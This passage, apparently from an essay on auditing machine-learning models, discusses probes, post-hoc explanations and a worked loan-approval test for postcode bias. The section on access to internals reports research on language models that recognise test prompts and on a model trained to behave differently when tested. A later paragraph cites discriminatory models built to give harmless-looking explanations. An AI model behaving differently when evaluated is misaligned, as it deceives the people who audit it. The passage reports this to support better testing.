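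Interpretable models can hardly replace large ones. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) agree in *Position* that large language models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The concession is more telling because Rudin is a co-author.

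Leonelli proposes a compromise in which a language model extracts facts from the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, draws the conclusion. A benefits office could then point to the exact step that led to a refusal. The proposal is still only a design, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will calculate correctly from the wrong income, so the office would still have to test the reading step as a black box.

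### Access to internals

Whether a model behaves differently during tests is hard to check from outside. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

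Queries alone could not have supplied this evidence. But a score of 0.7 means many prompts are misclassified, and a model may represent a difference internally without acting on it. Hua and colleagues also knew what to look for because they had put it in the model. For now, access to internals seems most useful for checking whether a behavioural test was fair.

### Using explanations as tests

Post-hoc explanations can contribute to an evaluation if people treat them as measurements, which Bordt and colleagues argue they are. In their definition, a statistic of a function takes a model, a data distribution and possibly one case, and returns a few numbers. SHAP values, LIME's coefficients, the closest counterfactual, a model's error rate and the standard measures of fairness all fit this definition, and calling some of them "explanations" doesn't give them any special authority.

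A statistic should have a clear connection to a question somebody wants answered. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactuals and anchors do, because it is clear what readers can and can't learn from each. They think feature attributions lack this connection. Many methods are presented as measuring which features are "important", but their results differ too widely for them all to be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues also think trust is too broad for any single statistic to capture.

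Practice falls short of this standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. In their checklist, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask whether any experiment could refute a claim made for an explanation, and they give "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague.

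A bank can meet the standard by choosing a question beforehand, such as "does postcode alone ever secure approval?", and stating what result would count against the model. It can then compare the explanation with a simple baseline and confirm the answer by querying the model directly.

The bank should write down the question before anyone looks at an explanation. Suppose a model has 20 features and each has an independent 5% chance of looking alarming through noise alone. At least one will then look alarming 64% of the time, and an analyst who can choose the question afterwards can nearly always find something to report. The same freedom lets a supplier pick a question whose answer favors the model.

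Next, the bank states the result that would count against the model. Here, one case is enough: an applicant with a low income and high debt whom the model declines without a favoured postcode and approves with one. This already rules out some explanations. For a person with a low income, high debt and a favoured postcode, SHAP with the 50/50 background gives these values for the faulty model f and the acceptable model g:

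| | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Score and decision | 0.5, approved | 0.3, declined |
| Income | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Debt | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Postcode | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The postcode's value is +0.15 in both, although the postcode secures approval in only one. An analyst who planned to judge the model by that value could not use it to tell the two apart.

A counterfactual search suits the question better. For a declined applicant with none of the three features, it returns "a favoured postcode" under f. Under g, no single change is enough, so it returns pairs of changes. An anchor search can also help, since the rule "favoured postcode" predicts approval with a precision of 1 under f and 3/4 under g. But a precision below 1 would show only that a favoured postcode is not always enough, which doesn't settle whether it is ever enough.

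The baseline is to change the postcode directly. The bank takes past declined applicants with a low income, high debt and no favoured postcode, gives each a favoured postcode, and resubmits the applications. In the three-feature model these applicants are all identical, so one query is enough to show that f fails, because the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. In a model with 200 features they differ in many other ways, so the bank might draw 3,000 of them at random. If none of the decisions changes, the bank can be 95% confident that a favoured postcode secures approval for fewer than about 0.1% of such applicants. This takes fewer queries than a single LIME explanation, for which Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies.

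Simple baselines are often hard to beat. An edge detector located planted triggers better than most attribution methods did. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite evidence that simpler methods steer language models better than sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into supposedly meaningful parts. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to know about a property such as fairness should use the statistic that measures it rather than infer it from a general-purpose explanation.

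Explanations become more useful when the bank doesn't know which column to change. Suppose the developers deleted the postcode column, and the model learned much the same rule from the code of the branch where people applied. Changing the postcode would then have no effect, so the test would find no problem even though the model still favours the same neighbourhoods. An analyst who ran LIME on approved applicants with low incomes and high debt might see the branch code at the top of the list. The baseline method is to change every column in turn, which takes at least 600,000 queries for 200 columns and 3,000 applicants. That costs a bank almost nothing if it runs the model on its own computers, but an outside examiner who pays for each query may find it much cheaper to start with a few dozen explanations.

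At this point, the analyst only suspects that the model relies on the branch code. To confirm it, the analyst should draw new applications and resubmit them with only the branch changed. The applications that prompted the suspicion can't be reused because they are bound to fit it. If the decisions flip, the model has failed.

If LIME shows nothing suspicious, the bank can't count that as a pass. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further, calling post-hoc methods structurally incapable of certifying that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. They cite work in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Discrimination is harder to hide when the bank tests the model with resubmitted applications, since each is a real application with one entry changed.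 The result holds only for the version tested, so the bank has to repeat the test every time it retrains the model.
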